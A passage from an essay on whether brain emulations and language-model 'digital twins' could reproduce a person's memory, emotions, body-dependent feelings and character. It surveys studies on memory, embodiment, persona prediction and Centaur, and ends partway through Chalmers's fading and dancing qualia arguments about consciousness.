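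### Memory and learning

In 1953, a surgeon treated the epilepsy of 27-year-old Henry Molaison, long known as patient H.M., by removing much of the hippocampus and surrounding tissue from both sides of his brain. Afterwards, Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him, though he kept his intelligence, his language and most of his childhood memories. He could hold a number in mind while he repeated it to himself, but he forgot conversations within minutes. The psychologist Brenda Milner reported that news of his uncle's death upset him badly, and that he forgot it and was just as upset each time he heard it again.

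An emulation without lasting changes in its synapses would be in a similar position, even with a complete hippocampus. It would have Ruth's memories up to the scan and none after. It might still follow a sentence to the end, because modellers can already reproduce some of the changes that synapses go through over a few seconds. In a standard model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, each synapse has a supply of resources that runs down with use and then recovers.

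Ruth's copy would be worse off than Molaison in one respect, because with fixed synapses it couldn't learn new motor skills. Milner asked Molaison to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had forgotten the earlier attempts. This kind of learning relies on parts of the brain that his surgeon had left alone. In the copy, those parts couldn't learn either, so it would never get used to its virtual hand.

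For the copy to learn, its builders have to choose a rule for changing its synapses. Many models use spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse gets stronger when the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker when the order is reversed. A rule like this can keep strengthening a synapse, because a stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire after the sending one. If each such pairing makes the synapse 1% stronger, 70 pairings double its strength. Modellers therefore add a correction, such as weakening all of a neuron's inputs when it fires too much.

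The corrected rule still can't explain everything that animals learn. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, points out that the rule requires two neurons to fire within about 40–60 milliseconds of each other, while animals can connect events that happen hours apart. A person who eats oysters at dinner and is sick in the night may avoid them for years. Cook also collects evidence that memories may not depend only on synapses. The hippocampus replaces most of its dendritic spines every two weeks, and fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it after metamorphosis has dismantled the relevant synapses.

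Cook suggests, speculatively, that patterns of gene activity in the cell nucleus hold the memory instead. He acknowledges that earlier proposals of this sort have won little support, because their proponents have to explain how information gets from the synapses to the nucleus and back in the second it takes to remember something. But gene activity does seem to matter for consolidation, the gradual fixing of a memory, wherever the brain stores memories. In a mouse experiment that Cook describes, keeping a memory for days required one protein that controls genes, and keeping it for weeks required two others.

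A simulation may not need to copy the chemistry that maintains memories. Nearly every large molecule in a cell except DNA wears out within months, so the brain has to keep renewing a memory to store it for decades, but a number in a computer's memory stays as it is. The simulation would still need the rules that determine whether a change in the brain lasts a minute, a week or fifty years, including the rules for forgetting. Without rules for forgetting, the copy might remember every place the person had ever parked.

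Sleep seems to help consolidate memories. After a rat has run through a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire again in the same order during deep sleep, several times faster, and many researchers think this replay helps other parts of the brain take over storing the memory. People also tend to remember more if they sleep soon after learning. Anyone employing Ruth's copy might be tempted to run it without sleep. If the model is faithful, the copy would then become as muddled as a human who has been awake for days. If somebody had removed its need for sleep, it might never consolidate its new memories.

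### Emotion and motivation

Some people with Parkinson's disease take drugs that imitate dopamine to help them move. A minority start to gamble, shop or eat compulsively, and often stop when a doctor lowers the dose. An emulation whose dopamine signal was slightly too strong might therefore pass Ruth's memory test but compulsively spend her savings. If the signal were far too weak, the emulation might know the answers but lack the motivation to give them. Modellers can't yet measure most of the chemicals they would need to reproduce. Zanichelli and colleagues report working sensors for only 12 to 15 of the hundreds of neuromodulators and neuropeptides.

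Hormones carry information from the rest of the body to the brain. Fat cells, for example, release the hormone leptin, and its level indicates how much energy the body has stored. A few children are born unable to make leptin. They are hungry almost all the time, and injections of the hormone bring their appetite close to normal. If a programmer leaves leptin out of Ruth's copy, the copy's hypothalamus, the brain region that regulates hunger, will respond as though she were starving. Somebody has to choose a value for every such signal and keep changing it through the day.

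In Karnofsky's sketch of digital life, Alice no longer watches what she eats, because "eating is just for pleasure". Much of that pleasure depends on being hungry first, so her designers would have to keep some hunger to preserve it. Giving her a healthy virtual back might not stop her back pain, because pain can continue without any signal from the part that seems to hurt, as it does in many people who have lost a leg. People born unable to feel pain injure themselves repeatedly. Alice's virtual body need not break, but if she could feel no pain at all, she would probably come to treat knives, stoves and quarrels differently.

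Signals from the lungs can also produce emotions. *Internally and externally generated emotions in people with acquired brain injury* describes a woman known as SM, who had damage to both amygdalas, small structures deep in the brain that respond to threats. Researchers could not easily frighten her, though her other emotions seemed normal. But when she and two other people with the same damage inhaled carbon dioxide, all three had panic attacks. One explanation is that frightening sights and sounds affect the brain by one route and the feeling of suffocation by another. An emulation with a complete amygdala but no simulated breathing might therefore be afraid of a snake but unable to panic from lack of air.

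### Growing up and living with others

A copy of an adult would inherit the results of decades of development, including a language, a conscience, a sense of what is embarrassing, and attachments to particular people. A digital person created without a brain scan would have to get these some other way.

A software mind that developed as a human brain does would presumably need years of care from an attentive adult, as children do. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project studied 136 young children living in Romanian institutions, which provided food and shelter but very little individual attention. Researchers randomly assigned the children either to foster families or to continued institutional care. The fostered children later had higher IQ scores and were more likely to form secure attachments, and those who moved before about the age of two generally did best.

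An adult copy would still need company and something to do. *Psychological time as information* summarises experiments in which people spent long periods in monotonous surroundings. Their thinking deteriorated, they had childish emotional reactions, their brain waves changed and they hallucinated. In the best-known experiments, at McGill University in the 1950s, healthy students lay on a bed wearing translucent goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs. The university paid them well for each day they stayed, but most gave up within a few days. An emulation could therefore break down in an empty virtual room even if everything had been copied correctly, and its builders might mistake the breakdown for a scanning error.

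A digital person could also become isolated by running too fast. If Ruth's copy ran a thousand times faster than her husband, a one-minute pause in his conversation would feel to the copy like nearly 17 hours. To stay close to him, the copy would have to slow down or persuade him to be uploaded too. In Karnofsky's sketch, some people go digital because their jobs require them to keep up with digital colleagues.

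### How much body is enough

Karnofsky thinks a digital person could manage with quite a simple body and surroundings. He writes in the Cold Takes FAQ that being able to talk, read and type "would go a long way". This is probably true for the sort of work he has in mind there, such as answering emails.

Zanichelli and colleagues make a broader case for a simple body. People lose limbs, receive new organs and hear through implants without losing their memories or becoming someone else. Their personalities also last through changes in hormones and mood. The brain maps the senses and muscles in an orderly way, which gives engineers a plausible place to connect a new body. This view assumes that the emulation can adapt, because one with fixed synapses would need a body almost identical to the old one.

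Copying the original body could help preserve a person's skills and temperament. Ruth's brain and spinal cord learned to move arms of a certain length and weight, so her tennis serve might not work with different arms. Her hormones and metabolism also helped set her usual mood and drives, so a copy with the wrong chemistry might remember her life accurately but have a different temperament.

Some theories of emotion give the body an even larger role. William James proposed in 1884 that the body reacts first and that the emotion is the feeling of that reaction, according to *Understanding Emotions*. On this view, someone who meets a bear feels afraid because her heart is pounding. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has revived the idea. According to *Mapping the emotional homunculus with fMRI*, he holds that people feel an emotion only after the brain has registered the accompanying bodily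 changes. If so, a digital person with hands and a voice but no heart or gut might feel little emotion, even while running from a bear.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* objects that it would be inefficient for the brain to produce a feeling by signaling the body and then measuring its reaction, since the brain has already worked out how to respond. Damasio answers that brain regions representing the body can sometimes produce the feeling without involving the body itself. An emulation would include those regions. If they can stand in for the body, it may need less of a body than Damasio's theory first suggests.

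Spinal injuries provide some evidence, because a complete break in the cord cuts most of the nerve traffic between the brain and the body below it. Strong emotion clearly survives. In the interviews reported in *Spinal Cord Injury as a Socially Lived Disability*, people described intense grief, fear and anger after their injuries. The studies disagree about subtler effects:

- Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, discuss an experiment by Pistoia and colleagues. People with complete injuries recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty judging their own emotions when they looked at frightening or angry scenes.
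- Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2012), in *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, compared 30 patients with 16 healthy people. The patients reported more depersonalisation, a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's body.
- *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* cites a 2019 study in which patients tended to work out what others were feeling by reasoning, more than by feeling it themselves.
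- Other researchers have found no clear change in emotion, according to *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation*. In that paper's own experiments on mice, brain rhythms driven by breathing helped to keep a frightened animal frozen but did not start the freezing.

A serious injury also changes a person's work, relationships and prospects, so these comparisons can't show that missing nerve signals caused the differences.

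Locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a brainstem stroke, leaves people aware but able to move little except their eyes. In a French survey published in 2011, 47 of the 65 patients who rated their well-being said they were happy, and the other 18 said they were unhappy. The most miserable patients may not have replied, so the true proportion of happy patients could be lower. Even so, many people with almost no control over their bodies evidently have a rich emotional life.

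All of these patients still had bodies, though. The vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut, doesn't run through the spinal cord, so it usually keeps working after a spinal injury. Hormones still reach the brain in the blood, and many locked-in patients can still feel touch. These cases suggest that Ruth's copy could do without legs, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it could do without hormones or signals from its organs. With a simple body, the copy would probably keep Ruth's memories and much of her character, but it might need at least simulated hormones, breathing and a heartbeat to feel as she used to. Whether it would need these in order to be conscious at all is a separate dispute.

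### Whether early emulations would stay human

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson argues that early emulations, which he calls ems, would stay psychologically close to humans. Like Karnofsky, he doubts that engineers who copied a brain without understanding it could easily redesign its personality. An em would remember a human life and still want friends, love, status and rest.

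People can change a brain without understanding it. Doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing how it worked, and the operator of an emulation could adjust every neuromodulator in the model and undo any change that went badly. Hanson also expects most emulations to be copies of fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people, so a typical emulation's personality would differ from that of most humans even before anyone modified it.

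Selection could then change them further. Suppose an operator makes 1,000 copies of a worker and gives each one small random changes, which shift its appetite for work with a standard deviation one-tenth of that among humans. The keenest copy would be about 0.32 human standard deviations above the original. After ten rounds, each starting from the keenest copy of the previous round, the total shift would be about 3.2 standard deviations. A worker who started out average would then be keener than all but about 1 human in 1,500.

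The calculation assumes that the changes add up and do no other harm. Hanson could fairly reply that most random changes to a working brain would damage it. But an employer would mainly notice damage that affected the work, and perhaps nobody would check whether the copy still cared about its children.

Hanson's argument also assumes that the emulation is faithful from the start. Builders who don't understand the brain can't easily redesign it, but they would also have trouble diagnosing faults, such as which missing hormone has made an emulation irritable, so early emulations could be less human than he expects.

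### Measuring the size of a mind

Several researchers have tried to measure the mind in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate the information rate of human behaviour from how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. An advanced typist presses ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the champion takes in about 65 bits, or 12 bits per second. Their other examples range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as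 many as 50 for recognising objects. By contrast, the colour-sensitive cells in one eye can send about 1.6 billion bits per second.

The figure of 10 is contested, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate includes only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. A typist's mood doesn't count unless it changes what she types. Her knowledge of English lowers the count because it makes the text predictable. If she has to type random letters, she types much more slowly.

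Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult remembers about a billion bits. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), he measured how quickly people take in lasting memories and how quickly they lose them, and worked out how much they would need to know to perform as they do. He put a word at about 30 to 50 bits. A vocabulary of 50,000 words would then take about 2 million bits, so almost all of the billion must be other knowledge. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* favors his approach over counting synapses because nobody knows how many synapses add to the brain's memory capacity.

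Counting synapses gives a much larger number. Bartol and colleagues (2015) studied pairs of synapses in a rat's hippocampus that connect one neuron's output fibre to the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair had received the same signals, so any difference in their sizes was probably noise. The differences were so small that the researchers could distinguish about 26 sizes, which corresponds to 4.7 bits per synapse (log₂ 26). Zheng and Meister round this up to 5 and multiply it by 10^14 synapses, which gives 5 × 10^14 bits.

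| What the estimate counts | Size |
|---|---|
| Choices a person makes in behaviour | about 10 bits per second |
| What an adult can show that they remember | about 10^9 bits |
| What a person could take in at 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years | 3 × 10^10 bits |
| Different states that 10^14 synapses could be in | 5 × 10^14 bits |

The synapse figure is about 500,000 times Landauer's because it measures how much the brain could store, while he measured how much it does store. It treats every combination of synapse strengths as possible, though most would not make a working brain, and it counts a memory many times if the brain spreads it across many synapses. Landauer speculated that this spare capacity makes human recall so flexible. The 100-year figure is larger than his mainly because it assumes a faster intake and leaves out sleep and forgetting.

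Landauer's figure could also be too low, because tests may miss things that people have learned without noticing. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only stripes within about 20 degrees of vertical, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. But learning that edges fall within a 40-degree range instead of 180 takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a good answer for simple facts about how the world looks, but it is less convincing for a dancer's balance or a mother's sense that her child is about to cry.

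None of these numbers measures psychological richness. Storing a billion bits doesn't give a phone desires, and a person can spend a year coming to terms with a message of about 30 bits.

### How a digital person would take bad news

The software copy of a woman named Ruth is in its virtual flat when her husband calls and says, "Your sister died this morning." The sentence's 30 characters carry about 30 bits of information, at 1 bit each. The table lists what the copy would need in order to react as Ruth would have.

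| Ruth's likely reaction | What the copy needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| **First minute** | | |
| She understands the words | Hearing, language, short-term memory | It loses the sentence halfway through |
| She thinks of her sister | Long-term memory, attachment | It hears about a stranger |
| She realises that Sunday's visit won't happen | Imagination, planning | It knows the fact but not what follows from it |
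| Her heart races and she cries | Threat and emotion circuits, neuromodulators, adrenaline, a simulated heart, lungs and face | It says the right things and feels oddly calm |
| She asks how her mother is | Speech, social understanding, concern for others | It goes back to its emails |
| **First night** | | |
| She stays tense for hours | Stress hormones that rise and fall slowly | It relaxes when the call ends |
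| She can't eat or sleep | Hunger signals, a body clock, sleep circuits | It has dinner and sleeps well |
| She wakes up and remembers | Plasticity, consolidation | It rings her sister in the morning |
| **First year** | | |
| She stops reaching for the phone | Learning from disappointment | It keeps reaching for years |
| Her grief comes back in waves and slowly eases | Mood regulation, forgetting, stable synapses | The grief never eases, or is gone in a week |
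| She mourns with her family | Relationships, shared surroundings, a similar running speed | It mourns alone |
| She gets used to being an only child | Memory of her own life, self-understanding | It still thinks of itself as somebody's sister |

The subsystems work at very different speeds. Adrenaline acts within seconds, while the stress hormone cortisol usually peaks 20 to 30 minutes after a shock begins. Someone who watched a model run perfectly for one minute could not tell whether it had a cortisol system.

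Learning from disappointment takes longer still. Many dopamine neurons fire less when an expected reward doesn't arrive, and the brain uses this signal to lower the expectation. In a simple model, the expectation V changes each time by a fraction a of the difference between V and the reward r that actually came:

new V = V + a(r − V)

Suppose Ruth's copy expects to hear her sister's voice whenever something funny happens, so the strength of the expectation, V, starts at 1. The voice never comes, so r is 0. If the learning rate, a, is 0.1, about half the expectation is gone after seven occasions, and about a tenth is left after 22. If a is 0 because the builders left the synapses fixed, the copy will expect the voice just as strongly after a thousand occasions. This rule covers only the habit, and grief involves much more.

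If Ruth's copy were too upset to work, its employer could also restore the version saved just before the call, which no one could have done with Ruth herself. That version would be cheerful and productive, but it wouldn't remember the call and would want to know whether her sister was still coming on Sunday.

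## Modelling a person from words and records instead of a brain

Ruth's copy would need a scan of her whole brain, which nobody can make yet and which might cost more than $100 billion. But a developer could build a model of her today from what she has said and written. The usual tool is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text. The developer can paste Ruth's interviews, messages or diary into the text the program reads before each question, and tell it to answer as she would. The developer can also fine-tune the program, which means changing its internal settings by training it further on this material. Researchers and companies often call the result a digital twin.

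### What a diary leaves out

Zanichelli and colleagues argue that a diary contains far too little information to work out the state of its writer's brain. Many different brains could have produced the same diary, so the researchers expect a model trained on it to invent missing childhood memories, whereas an emulation would find a memory's trace in its copied synapses or report that there wasn't one.

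Suppose Ruth writes 500 words a day in a diary for 60 years. At about six characters per word and 1 bit per character, the diary contains roughly 66 million bits, or 7% of the billion bits that Landauer estimated an adult remembers. A two-hour interview of 6,500 words contains about 39,000 bits.

A developer could train the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. Its answers would be more honest, but it still wouldn't have Ruth's memory of her seventh birthday.

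The argument is weaker for other parts of a person. Ruth shares most of her knowledge and habits with millions of people, and the language model has already learned about those from other texts. Her diary only has to supply what makes her different, and the model can predict some of that from the rest, though only experiments can show how much.

### Guessing one person's answers

Park, Zou and colleagues built models of 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They have since revised the study using Claude Opus 5.5, a current model from Anthropic. An AI interviewer spoke to each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, which covers politics, religion, family and work, and repeated it two weeks later. The researchers removed survey questions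 that overlapped with the interview, then had Opus 5.5 answer the rest as each participant.

| Source of the answers | Match with the participant's first answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5, given age, sex, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Opus 5.5, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
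| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92%, which sounds close to a copy. But giving the commonest answer every time would score 75% on that measure. Scored like Ruth's memory test, with the commonest answer as the rival, the best version gets

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2 = 67%

This is impressive for a method that cost $60 per participant. The interview alone gets 50%.

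The interviews contained direct answers to only about one in ten survey questions, and gave the model some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A rough picture of someone is evidently enough to guess many of their opinions. It wouldn't be enough to infer private memories, because knowing that Ruth votes and goes to church doesn't let the model work out what she was thinking on a train.

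The model did much worse at predicting what people do with money. Participants played five games for real payments, and in some they decided how much to share with another player or entrust to them. On a scale where the largest possible error is 1, the best-informed version of Opus 5.5 was wrong by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is involved.

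### Getting the group right and the person wrong

Another set of tests used *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions each. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited these people back for 19 new studies and gave their digital twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a particular news article.

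The twins scored 74.8% for accuracy, where 100% means giving exactly the person's answer every time. Having the person's extra answers made almost no difference, since a model given only basic demographic facts scored 74.6%, and one given no information about the person scored 73.4%.

They helped more with telling people apart. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic model. A correlation of 1 would mean the twins' answers rose and fell exactly in step with the people's, and 0 would mean no such relationship. A correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people.

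A twin can predict people's answers accurately without capturing how they differ from one another. If most people choose 5 on a seven-point scale, a twin that always chooses 5 is rarely far off. The twins tested had a milder form of this problem. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were on average closer to the answers of the model given no information about the person than to the person's own.

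Park and colleagues looked for the same faults in their revised study and found them much reduced. Given participants' interviews and surveys, Opus 5.5 agreed with the participant 73% of the time and with a model that had no personal information 64% of the time. Its answers had 87% of the spread of human answers, up from 70% when it was given only demographic facts. The newer model may explain part of the improvement, but the tests also differed. Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1 and asked about unfamiliar situations, while the General Social Survey asks about lasting attitudes and circumstances. They also tried several newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but none beat GPT-4.1's best correlation of 0.23.

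Twins can reproduce the behaviour of a group while revealing almost nothing about its members. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared the people in the Twin-2K-500 data with their twins on 12 classic experiments. In the framing experiment, which tests whether people respond differently when the same choice is reworded, the change in wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94. But among those who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their own twin's was 0.003, so their own twin predicted their answer hardly any better than someone else's twin would have.

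The median correlation of this kind across the experiments was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, but in that experiment the twins' group effect went slightly in the wrong direction, so success with individuals doesn't guarantee success with the group either. These twins used GPT-4.1-mini, a small older model. Wang and colleagues also tested newer models on a study of political attitudes. Newer models and fuller profiles improved some measures, but didn't reliably reduce the number of real people a researcher would need to question.

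Most people who die leave behind messages and photographs, not a two-hour interview. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models given people's Facebook posts could answer a 60-question personality test as those people would. Adding the posts didn't consistently improve the models' answers, and longer selections of posts didn't reliably help. The models often gave near-average scores to people whose real scores were unusually high or low. The models were old, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so a current model might do better with the same posts.

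### Whether the model works as the person does

Even a model that predicted all of Ruth's answers might produce them in a completely different way than she does. Park and colleagues also trained decision trees, a much simpler statistical method that doesn't process language, on other participants' survey answers. These trees are clearly not a copy of anyone's mind, but given a new person's demographics and remaining survey answers, they predicted 72.6% of the target answers, almost exactly as many as Opus 5.5.

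Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), is the best-known attempt to model human thinking in general with a language model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, using a dataset of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They trained it on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Centaur predicted the new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average score was equivalent to assigning a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It also did well on tasks it had not been trained on, including a set of logic problems.

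In these tests, Centaur could see each participant's earlier choices before it predicted the next one. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested what happens when it has to continue from its own choices. They explain the difference with a game that has two slot machines. One pays out more often until the odds switch halfway through. A program that repeats the player's last choice will predict most of the player's moves correctly, but if it plays alone, it will stay with the first machine even after the odds switch.

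Centaur had a milder version of this fault. When it played the slot machine game alone, it adapted weakly to the switch compared with a simple learning program, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all. It differed from people in a second slot machine game, where humans explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur alone on the same game and found that it earned about as many points as people and explored in a similar way. The two teams may disagree because they measured different things, since players can earn the same total with different strategies.

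Another criticism is that Centaur doesn't need to understand a task to predict people's choices. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order to press J every time. Centaur's predictions mostly didn't follow the order and were still more accurate than those of the specialised models. I think this is weak evidence, because the text still included the participants' earlier choices, and a good predictor should use those to infer that they weren't always pressing J. A more worrying result is that Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks when given only the choices, so it must have been using patterns in the sequence of key presses.

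Critics quoted in Science (2025) also complained that Centaur can recall too many digits and respond faster than any human. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) concludes that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it provides no mechanism for how people think. However, Binz and colleagues found that fine-tuning made Centaur's internal activity match human brain scans more closely. This is some evidence that Centaur resembles the brain, but activity in two systems can be correlated even if different processes produce it.

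None of these studies set out to reproduce one person's inner organisation, and it's hard to see how an interview could supply it. If Ruth had a stroke, an emulation of her brain could lose the same neurons and perhaps the same words. A language model prompted to imitate her has no part that corresponds to the damaged region, so it could only predict how a woman like Ruth would talk after a stroke.

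### Software minds copied from nobody

Suppose an emulation of Ruth's brain would have a full human psychology. The emulation is a program, and it would run exactly the same way if its builders had arrived at it without a scan, for example by growing a simulated brain from infancy in a simulated family. Anyone who accepts that uploading could produce a full human psychology should therefore accept that software that wasn't copied from anyone could have one too. The scan only makes such a program easier to find. This argument doesn't show that the methods companies now use to train AI will produce one.

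Current systems already have some of the abilities needed, such as conversing, reasoning and using a vast store of facts. The AI interviewer in Park and colleagues' study asked people about their childhoods and families and made up follow-up questions as it went. In pilot tests, its transcripts were as useful for predicting people's answers as transcripts from trained human interviewers.

It is less clear that these systems have stable characters. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) tested whether giving models a persona changed both how they described themselves and how they behaved in a separate session. The personas often changed the self-descriptions and usually made them more consistent, but behaviour didn't change to match. People also describe themselves inaccurately, but a model's description of itself as shy or loyal is very little evidence that it is either, since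 it learned from human writing how shy and loyal people talk.

Commercial training also seems to make models less like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, using data from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. The assistants predicted human choices less well, and the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The versions without assistant training kept getting better at predicting people. Centaur, whose extra training used human choices, did better than its base model on new tasks, so the loss comes from what developers train for. A mind that behaves less like a human isn't necessarily simpler. For example, a digital person who could remember 200 digits might still have a rich emotional life.

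Three other differences from human psychology look larger.

**Lasting learning.** A language model's internal settings usually stay fixed while people use it. Developers can give it written notes about earlier conversations, as in *Generative Agents* (2023), where characters in a simulated town kept a record of their experiences and used it to reflect and make plans. This is rather like giving Henry Molaison a notebook that he could read but never remember. Fine-tuning makes lasting changes, as Centaur shows, so lasting learning is possible in principle. It is still hard to engineer, because training a model on one thing can make it worse at others, while a person can learn to drive without forgetting how to cook.

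**Bodily needs.** A language model doesn't get hungry or tired. A programmer could easily add a hunger meter and tell the model when the meter runs low, but that would mostly change what the model says. Human hunger also affects what people notice, how patient they are and what they learn, and a designer could try to connect the meter to all of these. Some philosophers would object that the need still isn't real, because a program has nothing at stake when its meter reaches zero. If they are right, a language model couldn't have real bodily needs even in principle, but neither could an emulation of Ruth with simulated hormones.

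**A single continuous life.** The same model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and most of them have no effect on the others. None is part of a life that runs from childhood to old age. A company could instead run one copy without interruption, give it one body and one memory, and let it form relationships over decades. Most customers want an assistant that is available whenever they need it, so companies have little commercial reason to do this. The company could still duplicate that copy or restore an earlier version, but Ruth's employer could do the same to her emulation.

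## Judging the argument that the right program would be conscious

Suppose an emulation of Ruth's brain passed every test of memory and character, and grieved for her sister as Ruth would have. Her husband could still wonder whether it felt anything. Philosophers who think it would often rely on a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a person's neurons with electronic parts, one at a time.

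The best-known version is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He uses it to defend the principle that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same functional organisation has exactly the same experiences. He calls this organisational invariance. Functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. A description of it gives the number of parts, the states each can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the others and on the inputs. It has to be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. For a brain, Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

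Earlier arguments on this question had ended in conflicting intuitions. Ned Block imagined the population of China organised to act as a brain's neurons, and thought it bizarre that this would produce a group mind. Chalmers replies that it seems just as odd for 10^11 neurons to produce a mind, and they do. He hopes to resolve the conflict by showing that anyone who rejects his principle has to accept something very implausible, though he doesn't claim to have proved the principle. He grants that a duplicate without experience may be logically possible, since he is asking only what the actual laws of nature allow.

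### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, watching players in bright red and yellow. Surgeons replace his neurons with silicon chips that give the same outputs for the same inputs. Once two neighbouring neurons are gone, an ordinary digital link can replace the chemistry between them. The series ends with a brain made entirely of chips, whose owner Chalmers calls Robot. His argument runs as follows:

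1. Each replacement preserves the brain's functional organisation, so the person goes on talking and reasoning as before.
2. Suppose that Robot, at the end, has no experience.
3. Then experience either stopped suddenly at some replacement or faded over many.
4. It didn't stop suddenly. Otherwise, swapping one neuron, or even a few molecules, could switch off a whole field of experience, and no known fundamental law contains a jump like that.
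5. If it faded, someone in the middle of the series has faint experiences but judges them to be vivid.
6. A conscious, rational person whose thinking is unimpaired can't be so wrong about their own experience.
7. So experience didn't fade either, and Robot is conscious.

Chalmers calls the person in the middle Joe. Joe exclaims at the bright red uniforms while experiencing a tepid pink, and complains about a noise he hears only as a distant rumble. The argument depends most on premise 6, which says this can't happen. Chalmers acknowledges that some people are badly wrong about their experience, such as patients who have gone blind but insist they can see. But he thinks these patients' reasoning is damaged, while Joe's works as well as anyone's. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but then their behaviour and judgement change too.

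John Searle described a different way for experience to fade. As chips replace his neurons, the patient realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's brain could produce this horror, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did when he was thinking about basketball, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons did.

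Chalmers accepts that the reasoning also applies to stranger replacements for neurons. By that reasoning, the system would be conscious even if tiny people did the neurons' work, or if one person did it all by keeping written records of every neuron's state. Some readers will take this as a reason to reexamine the premises.

### Dancing qualia

Even if the first argument works, it shows only that Robot has some experience. Robot might see blue where the original person saw red. The people in the middle of the series might then see purple, but they wouldn't be wrong about how vivid their experiences were or how many shades they could tell apart. Chalmers therefore needs a further argument to show that Robot's experiences are of the same kind:

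1. Suppose Robot sees blue where the original person sees red.
2. Divide the replacements into ten equal steps. Red and blue are so different that at least one step must change the colour by a noticeable amount.
3. Take the brain as it is just before that step. Install the silicon circuit for the next tenth as a backup, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the chips in control.
4. Flipping the switch changes the colour of an apple on the desk.
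5. Both circuits do the same job, so the person doesn't start, exclaim or form the belief that anything has changed, even if the switch flips back and forth while they stare at the apple.
6. A rational person who was paying attention would notice such a large change.
7. So the colour doesn't change, and Robot sees red.

The dancing argument is the stronger one, because it would also rule out a switch that turned experience off altogether. If only the fading argument works, Ruth's copy might feel something unrecognisable when it hears her husband's voice. If the dancing argument works too, and the copy has the same functional organisation as Ruth, his voice sounds the same to the copy as it did to her.

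### Whether a person would notice

Both arguments assume that people can tell when their experience is very different from what they believe it to be. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, denies that this holds for the switch. The front of the brain receives exactly the same signals whichever way the switch is set. If noticing depends on those signals, we should expect the person to miss the change, however large it is.

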